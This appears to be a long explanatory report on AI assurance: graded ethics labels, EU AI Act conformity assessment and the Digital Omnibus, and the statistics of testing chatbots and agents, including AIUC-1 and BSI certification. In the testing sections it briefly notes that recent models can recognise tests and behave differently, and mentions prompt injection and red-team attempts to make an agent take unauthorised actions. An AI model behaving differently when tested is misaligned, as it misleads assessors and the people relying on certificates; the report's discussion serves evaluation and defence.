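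Renewable energy counts more than twice as much towards fairness as a search for bias does, because it is one of three questions under its criterion and the search for bias is one of seven. Few people would choose these weights deliberately. The 2020 report had given environmental sustainability a separate grade, but the specification moved it under fairness, along with working conditions in the supply chain. A vendor could therefore ignore discrimination, get a G for that criterion and an A for the other two, and show a C for fairness. A bank customer who worries that the chatbot treats people with foreign names worse wouldn't guess that renewable energy had raised the grade.

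Unequal weights would also need a justification, and the group's point about deduction applies to them as much as to the questions. But anyone can work out the specification's weights and object to them, which is an advantage over IEEE's CertifAIEd scores, whose formula is not published.

Skipping questions also changes the weights. The privacy criterion on consent has four questions, and the last three are skippable. Suppose the vendor gets an A for explaining the privacy risks to users and a D for the design of its consent process. The other two questions are about people who never use the chatbot: whether they can see the privacy assessment, and whether they can correct data about themselves. The vendor gets a G on both, so the average is (0 + 3 + 6 + 6) ÷ 4 = 3.75, an E. If the vendor persuades the assessor that the chatbot collects nothing about such people, both questions are skipped,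 and the average becomes (0 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.5, a C. An assessor should resist that claim, because when the customer mentions her brother's gambling, the chatbot collects data about him.

### Evenly spaced grades

The grades rank the answers from best to worst, but averaging them also treats every step between grades as equally large. On data origin, a vendor with no records gains three points by writing the single line that earns a D. It gains three more by expanding that line into complete datasheets, which takes far more work and gives outsiders far more information.

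The assumption also decides which products get the same grade. Suppose one vendor has sketchy notes on both the origin and the characteristics of its data, and gets a D for each. Another has an excellent analysis of its data's characteristics but no record of its origin, and gets an A and a G. Both average 3, which is a D. If the drafters had scored a G as 10 instead of 6, the first vendor would still get a D, but the second would get an F. The right number can't be found by measurement, because it depends on how bad one thinks a missing record is.

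Rounding gives vendors a reason to look for cheap improvements. A product with criterion scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 averages 1.5 and gets a C. Improving any one criterion by a single step lowers the average to 1.25, which earns a B. The vendor will sensibly pick the criterion that costs least to improve, which may well mean better paperwork. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for the individual answers behind each letter grade.

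### What grade is good enough?

The label describes a product, and others decide what is acceptable. A system that estimates whether convicted criminals will reoffend would get the same letters whether it was used in parole hearings or to plan support after release. To help decide what is acceptable, the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a second step that sorts uses into five classes by how much harm the system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. Uses in the lowest class need no ethical assessment, and such a system should not be used at all for those in the highest. A recommendation algorithm could be in one class when it picks clothing advertisements and another when it controls access to medicines.

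Hallensleben calls the choice of acceptable levels "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction". It is fair to leave this choice to each jurisdiction, since engineers at VDE have no mandate to decide how much privacy bank customers deserve. The bank therefore can't use a C alone to decide whether to buy.

### From one label to several standards

VDE wanted the label to spread. When it partnered with Confiance.ai, a French research programme with partners such as Airbus and Renault, VDE quoted Hallensleben as convinced that, worldwide, only products with the label would ultimately succeed. His 2023 slides describe an "AI Trust Alliance", then still being set up, that would license the label to companies. They could declare their own grades or have an outside body audit them. The OECD's catalogue entry for the label lists no use cases, so the specification's influence is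 easier to see in later schemes than on products.

The first of these was the Joint Specification V1.0, which the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced on 21 November 2024. To write it, IEEE, VDE, the French association Positive AI and IRT SystemX, the institute that coordinates Confiance.ai, merged the CertifAIEd criteria, VDE SPEC 90012 and Positive AI's own framework. The specification uses grades on six principles, whereas most certificates are pass or fail. Accountability isn't one of the six, although it had its own letter on the German label and its own criteria at IEEE. The partners meant the specification to be the basis of an "AI Trust label" and handed it to IEEE to turn into a formal standard.

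That project is P8000.1, which restores accountability as one of seven principles, each scored separately. IEEE wants the method to account for how the principles depend on one another, which simple averaging within each value can't do. It also wants assessors to select criteria that suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This respects Hallensleben's point about politics, but two products with the same fairness score may then have been assessed against different criteria.

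The working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026, and IEEE's news page had listed no further step by the middle of the year. A draft has to pass a ballot and go before IEEE's standards board to become a standard. IEEE plans to base a rating service and a certification programme on the finished standard.

Germany moved faster with MISSION KI, a government-funded project. Acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, ran it from May 2023 to December 2025 and produced a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold in EU law, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the standard and an online testing portal on 26 November 2025. The standard's questions draw on VDE SPEC 90012 and two other German catalogues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security.

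MISSION KI keeps the four levels of VCIO but grades only from A to D and uses the grades differently. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, another entry in the tools catalogue, a company first analyses how much protection its particular use requires. Each criterion then has a minimum grade, and a high need for protection requires an A. If the bank's chatbot has a high need on personal data and gets a B, it fails. A good result on one criterion can no longer offset a bad one on another, much as the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended in 2020. Answers within a criterion are still combined into one rating, so some compensation may remain there.

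A company can also leave out values that hardly matter for its product, but it must always include reliability. Software that distributes electricity, for instance, could leave out discrimination, which plays little part there.

The weak point is now the analysis of needs, which the company carries out itself, with optional outside validation. A vendor that rates the need for privacy as moderate faces a lower requirement, even if it does all the later arithmetic correctly. A pass applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the purpose changes or the system changes significantly. The standard doesn't estimate how much risk remains.

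There is little evidence from practice. *TrustifAI*, a project page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes a MISSION KI innovation and quality centre in Kaiserslautern for applications in health and wellbeing. In its catalogue, the OECD invites users of the standard to report their experience but lists no use cases, as with the older label.

The project has ended, but the standard is still in use as a commercial service. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers companies an introductory workshop, help with analysing their needs, support throughout the assessment and a final report that VDE and the customer write together. VDE describes this as consulting. If the chatbot's vendor shows the bank such a report, the bank should treat it as a well-organised self-assessment and look first at how much protection the vendor decided its customers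 needed.

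## What does European law require before an AI product may be sold?

MISSION KI wrote its standard for AI products below the high-risk threshold in European law. Above that threshold, assessment is a legal duty. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets certain requirements before selling it or putting it into service. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. An organisation that uses the system, as the bank uses its chatbot, is a deployer.

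These duties have not started yet. Standards and national authorities were running late, so the European Union postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

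### Which products are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness.

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only makes a lift more efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

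The bank's chatbot is on neither list while it answers questions about fees and lost cards, so it needs no conformity assessment. Its provider still has other duties under the Act, such as helping its staff to understand AI, marking the chatbot's text as artificially generated, and making sure that customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the bank starts using the chatbot to assess the creditworthiness of loan applicants, this change of purpose makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank has to do the assessment. The vendor must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The bank should therefore look for such a clause before changing the chatbot's purpose.

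A provider may also argue that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. Software that copies CVs into a uniform layout would probably qualify, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of individuals, so software that ranks applicants would not qualify. Nobody checks the provider's argument in advance. The provider writes it down, registers the system in an EU database and shows the argument to the authorities if they ask. The Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, so the public can see only which exemption the provider claims.

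### What the provider has to demonstrate

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus changed little in the requirements themselves. A tool that screens CVs must meet the following requirements.

| Requirement | For the CV-screening tool | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find out how the tool could harm applicants, and reduce those risks | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
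| Data | Train and test it on relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible | How representative is sufficient |
| Technical documentation | Keep a file from which an authority can check compliance | How much detail to include |
| Logs | Record events automatically | Which events matter |
| Instructions | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it fails | What a recruiter will understand |
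| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, override and stop the tool | Whether a busy recruiter will |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently at an appropriate level | Which level is appropriate |

The EU AI Act requires providers to set their own metrics and thresholds in advance, suited to the system's purpose, and to test against them. Suppose a hiring tool, in a test on equally qualified applicants, shortlists 30% of the men and 25% of the women. It passes if the provider had set a maximum gap of six percentage points, but fails if the provider had set four. A company that follows IEEE 7000 can also choose its own thresholds. Under the Act, however, an authority can challenge the provider's choice, and laws against discrimination apply whatever the threshold.

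Providers also need a quality management system, which includes a plan for collecting and reviewing experience with the product after release. This post-market monitoring is the part of the Act most likely to produce evidence about outcomes.

### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these requirements more precise. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. According to its *General FAQ*, every standard it cites in the Official Journal will have an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements, but it may instead prove compliance in some other way.

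The first standard, EN 18286, was published in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for providers' quality management systems in any sector. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of technology rules, reports that EN 18286 applied from 14 October 2026, following its citation.

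EN 18286 concerns how a provider organises its work. The maker of the CV-screening tool can use it to set up testing procedures, but it does not specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. It also gives no presumption that the tool's data or accuracy are good enough. Those matters depend on the other standards.

The people who write the standards will decide some questions that the legislators left open. The European Ombudsman has investigated how transparent and inclusive the standard-setting process is and how the Commission reviews the resulting standards. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it is contentious how far, if at all, technical requirements can express fundamental rights. If the standards arrive late or neglect fundamental rights, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

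### A CV-screening tool

For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system, a procedure the Act calls internal control. The maker of the CV-screening tool first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements in the table. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It can also pay for a voluntary certificate, but this doesn't replace internal control.

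If the provider is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for that compliance, and must keep the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. An employer can infer from the marking only that the provider has declared the tool compliant.

The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. If the provider's documentation describes monthly retraining on new job advertisements and sets limits on how far the results may shift, updates within those limits need no new assessment. Replacing the underlying language model would need one if the provider hadn't planned for it and the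 tool's accuracy or fairness suffered.

This rule encourages providers to plan ahead, because they can then improve their products without repeating the paperwork, but it also encourages vague plans. If the documentation lists "improvements to the model" as a planned change, the provider could argue that almost any change was planned. The provider also makes the first decision about whether a change is substantial.

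### A biometric identification system

Cameras that compare everyone who enters a bank with a database of known fraudsters perform remote biometric identification, which Annex III covers where other laws permit it. Annex III does not cover verification, such as checking a customer's face against her own passport photo.

The camera company may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's requirements. If no such standards or specifications exist, or if the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Applying EN 18286 does not give the company this choice, because that standard covers quality management rather than the requirements for the system. The company will need a notified body unless the Commission fills that gap.

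A notified body's assessment goes much deeper than most voluntary schemes do. The body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. If the company's tests don't convince the body, it can run others, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the model. If the training data are inadequate, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most four years, during which the notified body returns for audits and may test the system again. The body's identification number appears next to the CE marking, so a buyer can tell that a third party was involved.

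Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. This rules out much of the help that an IEEE assessor gives to applicants. If the police want to use the cameras, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus generally makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment. The AI Office delegates the work to a notified body, and the provider pays for it.

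A notified body is designated for only certain kinds of AI. The Omnibus introduced codes for these kinds, such as one for remote biometric identification and another for systems that process images and video. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the work each may do, so the camera company can see which ones it can use.

Letting providers that follow complete standards skip the notified body makes sense if those standards leave little to judgment. An engineer can measure whether a bolt bears the required load, and an outsider would get the same result. A standard for cameras could be equally precise if it set a maximum rate of false matches for each group of people. If it only required the company to choose a suitable rate, the company would decide what counts as suitable, and no outsider would check that decision.

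### A medical device and a machine

AI in a regulated product follows the procedures in the law for that product. Most of these laws draw on eight standard modules, lettered A to H, some of which have variants. In module A the manufacturer checks its own product. In module B a notified body examines the design, often along with a specimen, and in module C the manufacturer then ensures that its products match the approved type. In module G a notified body examines each individual product, and in module H it assesses and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system.

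Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which procedures apply to which categories of AI product. For machinery whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, for example, the manufacturer can choose module B with C, G alone, or H alone. Each of the eight modules applies to at least one product.

They found that whether AI in a product is high-risk depends on laws mostly written without AI in mind. If the product's law doesn't require third-party assessment, the AI in it isn't high-risk, even if adding the AI made the product more dangerous. Their worst example concerns custom-made medical devices. Software that guides treatment can belong to the highest risk class because an error could kill the patient. But if a manufacturer makes the software for one particular patient, and it isn't part of an implant, no notified body has to assess it. The AI then isn't high-risk under the AI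 Act, so the Act's requirements for data, testing and human oversight don't apply.

Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction. They analysed the Act as it stood before the Omnibus, but little has changed on this point. The new definition of a safety component doesn't solve the problem, because the Act still makes it a condition that the product's own law requires a third-party assessment.

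The Omnibus also helps clarify whether AI counts as high-risk when the law lets a product's manufacturer avoid a third party by following harmonised standards. Suppose an AI system brakes a ride-on toy car before it hits a wall. If the toymaker follows the toy standards, it needs no notified body, so on a literal reading the AI isn't high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it should still count, since the Act has a rule for high-risk products in this position. The amended text supports them, because under it high-risk status doesn't affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. The toymaker can therefore still avoid the notified body, but only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system.

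Their other main finding was that several procedures, including modules B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues think this makes the assessment inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. A notified body might approve software for reading brain scans without asking what the manufacturer would do if accuracy fell after hospitals bought new scanners.

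The Commission proposed requiring the audit but also dropping the Act's own checks on the technical documentation. Under module H, a notified body could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI. The final law avoids both problems.

| Version of the rules for regulated products | Audit of quality management | Checks on the AI's documentation, with tests if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | Only if the product's law requires it | Required |
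| Commission's proposal of 2025 | Required | Only if the product's law requires them |
| Omnibus as adopted in 2026 | Required, with later surveillance | Required |

The law on medical devices already requires a notified body to assess the brain-scan software, because a missed stroke could kill someone. From August 2028 that body will also check the software against the AI Act's requirements and audit the manufacturer's quality management. The manufacturer will then issue a single declaration of conformity for both laws. Notified bodies for medical devices may do this work before they have a separate designation for AI if their independence and expertise have already been checked, but they must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028.

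By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product-specific law already gives at least as much protection as the AI Act. Providers may then be able to drop the overlapping duties.

The Omnibus removed machinery from this arrangement by moving it to a part of Annex I where the sector's own law governs almost everything. If a saw has a camera and a self-learning system that stops the blade when a hand comes near, the AI Act still classifies the system as high-risk, but the requirements will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add AI rules to that regulation, with protection consistent with the AI Act's, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

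The Omnibus's fix for medical devices therefore doesn't apply to the saw. Its manufacturer could choose modules B and C, which don't require an audit of quality management. The Commission's new rules must reflect the AI Act's duties on quality management, but the Omnibus didn't change the machinery modules. It is unclear whether a notified body will have to check that the manufacturer fulfils those duties.

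Jacobs and colleagues work for an organisation that accredits assessors, so they may favour more assessment. But anyone can compare their table with the laws, and legislators eventually agreed with them on quality management.

### Products already on sale

The duties will not apply to some products on sale after the new dates. If the provider of the CV-screening tool puts it on the market before 2 December 2027, the tool stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy before that date can keep selling the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

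A provider could therefore release a tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Few software companies could accept that limit for long. The exemption is more valuable for products that change slowly, such as an AI component in a lift. An employer who buys a CV-screening tool in 2028 should ask when it first went on sale, since a missing CE marking may only mean that the tool is old.

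### Is self-assessment good enough?

The provider of the CV-screening tool chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the tool has passed, and it earns nothing from the tool until it does. A careless assessment leads to the same CE marking as a careful one. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control requires only a single check of the quality management system and the monitoring plan. Nobody has to check later whether the provider follows them, whereas a notified body would.

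The main argument for self-assessment is that there may not be enough competent assessors. In the recitals to the Act, the legislators explained that they were limiting third-party assessment at first because existing certifiers had their experience in product safety. National arrangements for conformity assessment then arrived late, which was one of the reasons for the Omnibus and suggests that the legislators were right to worry. If ten notified bodies could each assess 20 hiring tools a year, a thousand tools would take them five years, unless they rushed. It would be better to use them where a mistake could kill someone or put a whole crowd under surveillance.

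Cost is another argument for internal control. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, legislators should choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. The fee for an outside assessment would burden small providers most, and they would still have to do nearly all the work of internal control to prepare for it. The provider also knows its system better than any outside assessor.

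Defenders of self-assessment can add that market surveillance authorities have the power to demand the provider's documentation, test the product and order it off the market. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The possibility of inspection gives a company a reason to document its product honestly. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE marking doesn't protect a provider from product liability, which is another reason for care.

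These deterrents work best when harm is visible. If the saw injures someone, an accident report will follow and the victim can sue. A woman whom the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects will probably receive a polite email and never learn how the tool treated other women. She therefore has no reason to make a complaint that would lead the authority to open the file. EU product-liability law wouldn't help her much, because it covers injuries and damage to property or data, not a lost job opportunity. Self-assessment is thus the rule for many of the products whose failures are hardest for outsiders to notice.

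Instead of sending every hiring tool to a notified body, authorities could audit a random sample of self-assessed products each year. Notified bodies have weaknesses too, since the provider usually picks and pays them. Random audits would need far fewer experts and wouldn't depend on complaints, though they would catch some bad products only after they had been in use for a while. They would also provide the surveillance that Jacobs and colleagues find missing.

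The law allows the Commission to require that notified bodies assess hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It can't judge how well internal control works until providers have used it for some time, and they don't have to start before December 2027.

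## How can a product be tested when its answers vary and its model changes?

Whether a provider assesses its own product or pays a notified body to do it, the assessor has to judge millions of future conversations from a few hundred test ones. A small sample is enough for kettles, because those from the same production line have the same parts and people use them for one thing. A laboratory can boil a few dry, check that each switches off, and expect the next ten thousand to do the same.

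The bank's chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Customers can also type anything they like, so no list of test questions covers everything. And the AI company may update the model without the vendor doing anything. If it does so after the laboratory's tests, customers are no longer using quite the same chatbot that the laboratory tested.

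AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions, add another difficulty. Suppose the vendor lets the chatbot block cards and refund fees. The bank can correct a wrong answer about a fee, but it may never recover a refund sent to the wrong account. Mistakes also accumulate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an audit firm's guide to certifying agents, notes that an agent typically goes through hundreds of decision cycles before a human sees the output. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, it will complete a 20-step task without a serious mistake 98% of the time, but a 200-step task only 82% of the time. A laboratory that tested only single steps would greatly overestimate how safe the agent is.

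### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a laboratory puts 300 questions to the chatbot and finds no wrong answers. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If the chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

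The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A chatbot with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, so a test with no failures is decent evidence that the rate is lower.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
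| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Whether 10,000 failures per million are acceptable depends on the failure. The bank could probably accept 10,000 customers getting the wrong opening hours, but not 10,000 customers whose stolen cards stay active. To show that the failure rate for stolen cards is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. At two minutes to read and judge each answer, testing for this one kind of mistake would take 1,000 hours.

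If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7 ÷ n, so the laboratory needs roughly 475 tests to show a failure rate below 1%, instead of the 300 it needs when there are no failures.

A rule that allows no failures can also fail good products. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a failure rate one tenth of the 1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. Its vendor will reasonably want a retest, but retests also help bad products pass. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. An assessor should therefore report every attempt.

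By this measure, real test counts provide less assurance than they seem to. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced that its own agent product, aIQ Capture, underwent more than 900 technical tests before being certified. If all 900 had tested for the same failure and found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.33%. But they covered at least four kinds of problem, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (text that causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions). With 225 clean tests for each kind, the bound for each would be 1.3%, or about 13,000 failures per million conversations.

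### Test prompts are not a random sample

These bounds assume that the tests are independent and typical of real use. Test prompts are rarely either.

People who write tests often take one scenario and reword it. Suppose the 300 questions are 30 scenarios in ten versions each. If the chatbot treats all versions of a scenario alike, the laboratory has really run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. If the versions are only partly alike, a formula from survey statistics gives a rough number of independent tests:

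**effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

Here m is the number of versions per scenario, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 questions provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5.5%. A laboratory that finds no failures can't estimate r from its results, so it has to assume a value.

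Unrepresentative test questions can be worse. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers 0.1% of the time to customers who write fluent English and 5% of the time to those who don't. If 2% of the test questions are in broken English, the laboratory should expect about 2,000 failures per million conversations. If 20% of the bank's customers write that way, the real figure is about 10,800. Running more tests with the same mix of questions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

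Testers who play the attacker look for prompts that make the product fail, so they find far more failures than ordinary customers would. Their results help the vendor fix weaknesses but don't measure how often the product fails in normal use. They don't measure how often it fails under attack either, because a fraudster who finds one prompt that works can use it a thousand times.

The laboratory could get a more natural mix by letting people use the product. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls an evaluation "field testing" when human testers interact with an application in realistic settings. Even then, the testers aren't customers who have just lost a card. Recent models can also recognise some tests and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to real use.

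### Singapore's pilot

In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how to test real applications of generative AI. It matched 17 organisations deploying such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot was meant to collect good practice and didn't certify anything.

Its lessons apply well to the statistical problems. The participants had to work out which risks mattered in each setting before they could design useful tests. Suitable test data rarely existed, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases, often with AI's help. Testing only the final output was sometimes not enough, and checks at intermediate steps helped explain failures. In the bank's case, such a check would show whether the chatbot had misread the current fee table or retrieved last year's.

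The pilot also found that language models can help judge answers, but need careful design and comparison with human judgement. Failures that an automated judge misses weaken the bound on the failure rate. If the judge misses one failure in five, 300 tests with no detected failures give a bound of 1.25% rather than 1%. If it misses half, the bound is 2%. The bank could have staff reread a random sample of the answers the judge passed, though a small sample will contain few of the rare failures that matter most.

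### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, includes repeated testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the 51 requirements as of July 2026. They are grouped into six areas.

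| Area | Requirements | What one of them would mean for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Customers can't see each other's data |
| Security | 10 | The vendor detects attempts to trick the agent |
| Safety | 12 | The agent doesn't stray into medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent doesn't invent fees |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model |
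| Society | 2 | The agent has guardrails against helping with cyberattacks |

Six of the 51 call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers look at resistance to attacks, harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, other product-specific risks, hallucinations, and tool calls (actions an agent takes through other software). Which tests apply depends on what the agent can do. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an entry in myctrl.tools' online copy of the standard, lists the hallucination test as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. The entry on tool calls lists that test as mandatory for agents that automate tasks, so the bank's agent would need it once it could refund fees.

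AIUC works through the case of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows how it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits its transactions and records its tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. The report records the criteria for passing, the findings, the repairs and the retest. This process gives much better evidence about a product than a file of policies and screenshots. The bank, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

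The requirements specify how often to test, but not how many prompts to use or how many failures are too many. *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, advertises "thousands of adversarial simulations" that an agent either passes or fails. Three thousand independent tests without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1%, but simulated attacks that reuse the same techniques aren't independent. For each risk, the bank should ask for the number of tests, the number of failures and the pass mark.

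In the society area, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. There may be no test of whether the vendor's instructions and tools have made the agent easier to misuse. Yet AIUC itself argues in its submission that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled.

### Who tests, who audits and who insures

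According to Schellman, AIUC's staff first look for gaps in a vendor's safeguards and help close them. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the file.

Schellman was the first auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, while certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 can get accreditation from an outside body.

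In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor chooses the auditor and also the scope, since AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis to the companies that paid them.

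AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would affect AIUC directly. The insurance is optional and can cover up to $50 million, according to SafeBase (2026), a company that helps vendors share security documents with buyers. The podcast adds that the insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London market.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. If other insurers carry most of the risk, they would pay most of any claim over a bad agent, while AIUC would lose some future income and goodwill. If the vendor buys no insurance, there is no claim to pay. Insurers also pay only for losses that somebody notices, so they pay nothing when a customer wrongly believes she can't get a refund and never asks again.

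AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That danger applies to AIUC-1 too. If one company tests every agent a bank uses, a weakness in its tests could affect them all.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) says it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. SOC 2 is the AICPA's existing framework for reports on a service company's controls, which many business customers already ask for.

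Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 could spare a vendor some duplicate work and give the bank a fuller account of the company behind the agent. But Zeltser notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents. Evidence about the agent's behavior still has to come from AIUC-1, and adding SOC 2 doesn't enlarge AIUC-1's test samples.

### BSI's three schemes

BSI launched separate schemes for biometrics, language models and product risk management in the same month (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The schemes produce quite different evidence.

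The biometrics scheme offers conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act. Sims reports in *Security Matters* that BSI's accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by physical or behavioural attributes. Accreditation alone doesn't make BSI a notified body, so a provider that needs one should check the Commission's list.

It is easier to run many tests on a biometric system than on a chatbot, because a face match is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. One photograph each of 1,000 people makes 499,500 pairs in which the system should find no match. But those pairs aren't independent, because each face appears in 999 of them. A system that does badly on one group of faces may also look fine if the laboratory has few photographs of that group.

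BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes tests that use "defined, measurable criteria" to assess a model that a company has adapted for its own use. These tests suit the bank's chatbot better than a general test of the licensed model would, because they cover the vendor's changes. The bank would still need to know which criteria BSI used, how many prompts it tried, who judged the answers and which version it tested.

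For the risk-management scheme, BSI assesses how a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of an AI product. The assessment can reveal that nobody at the vendor has thought about stolen cards. A good result is evidence of a sensible process, but showing that failures with stolen cards are rare still takes 30,000 conversations.

### When should a certificate lapse?

Suppose the chatbot handles 3,000 conversations a day and fails in 0.1% of them. The AI company then updates the model, and the failure rate rises to 1%, which adds 27 failures a day. The table shows the estimated number of extra failures customers would experience before someone notices the problem, assuming the update comes at a random time and the next check detects it.

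| Rule | Average delay | Extra failures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate expires after 12 months | 6 months | 4,900 | Nobody checks changes in between |
| An outsider retests every 3 months | 6 to 7 weeks | 1,200 | The same, for a shorter time |
| The vendor must retest before a change goes live | None | 0 | The vendor has to know about the change |
| The bank reviews a sample of conversations each week | About a week | 190 | Customers meet the failures first |

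The simplest rule is for a certificate to expire on a fixed date, which anyone can check. Products then have to be reassessed even if they haven't changed, which is useful because attackers find new methods and standards improve. But a chatbot can change long before a one-year certificate expires. xAI changed Grok's instructions twice within three days in July 2025, so both changes could have fallen between even monthly renewals.

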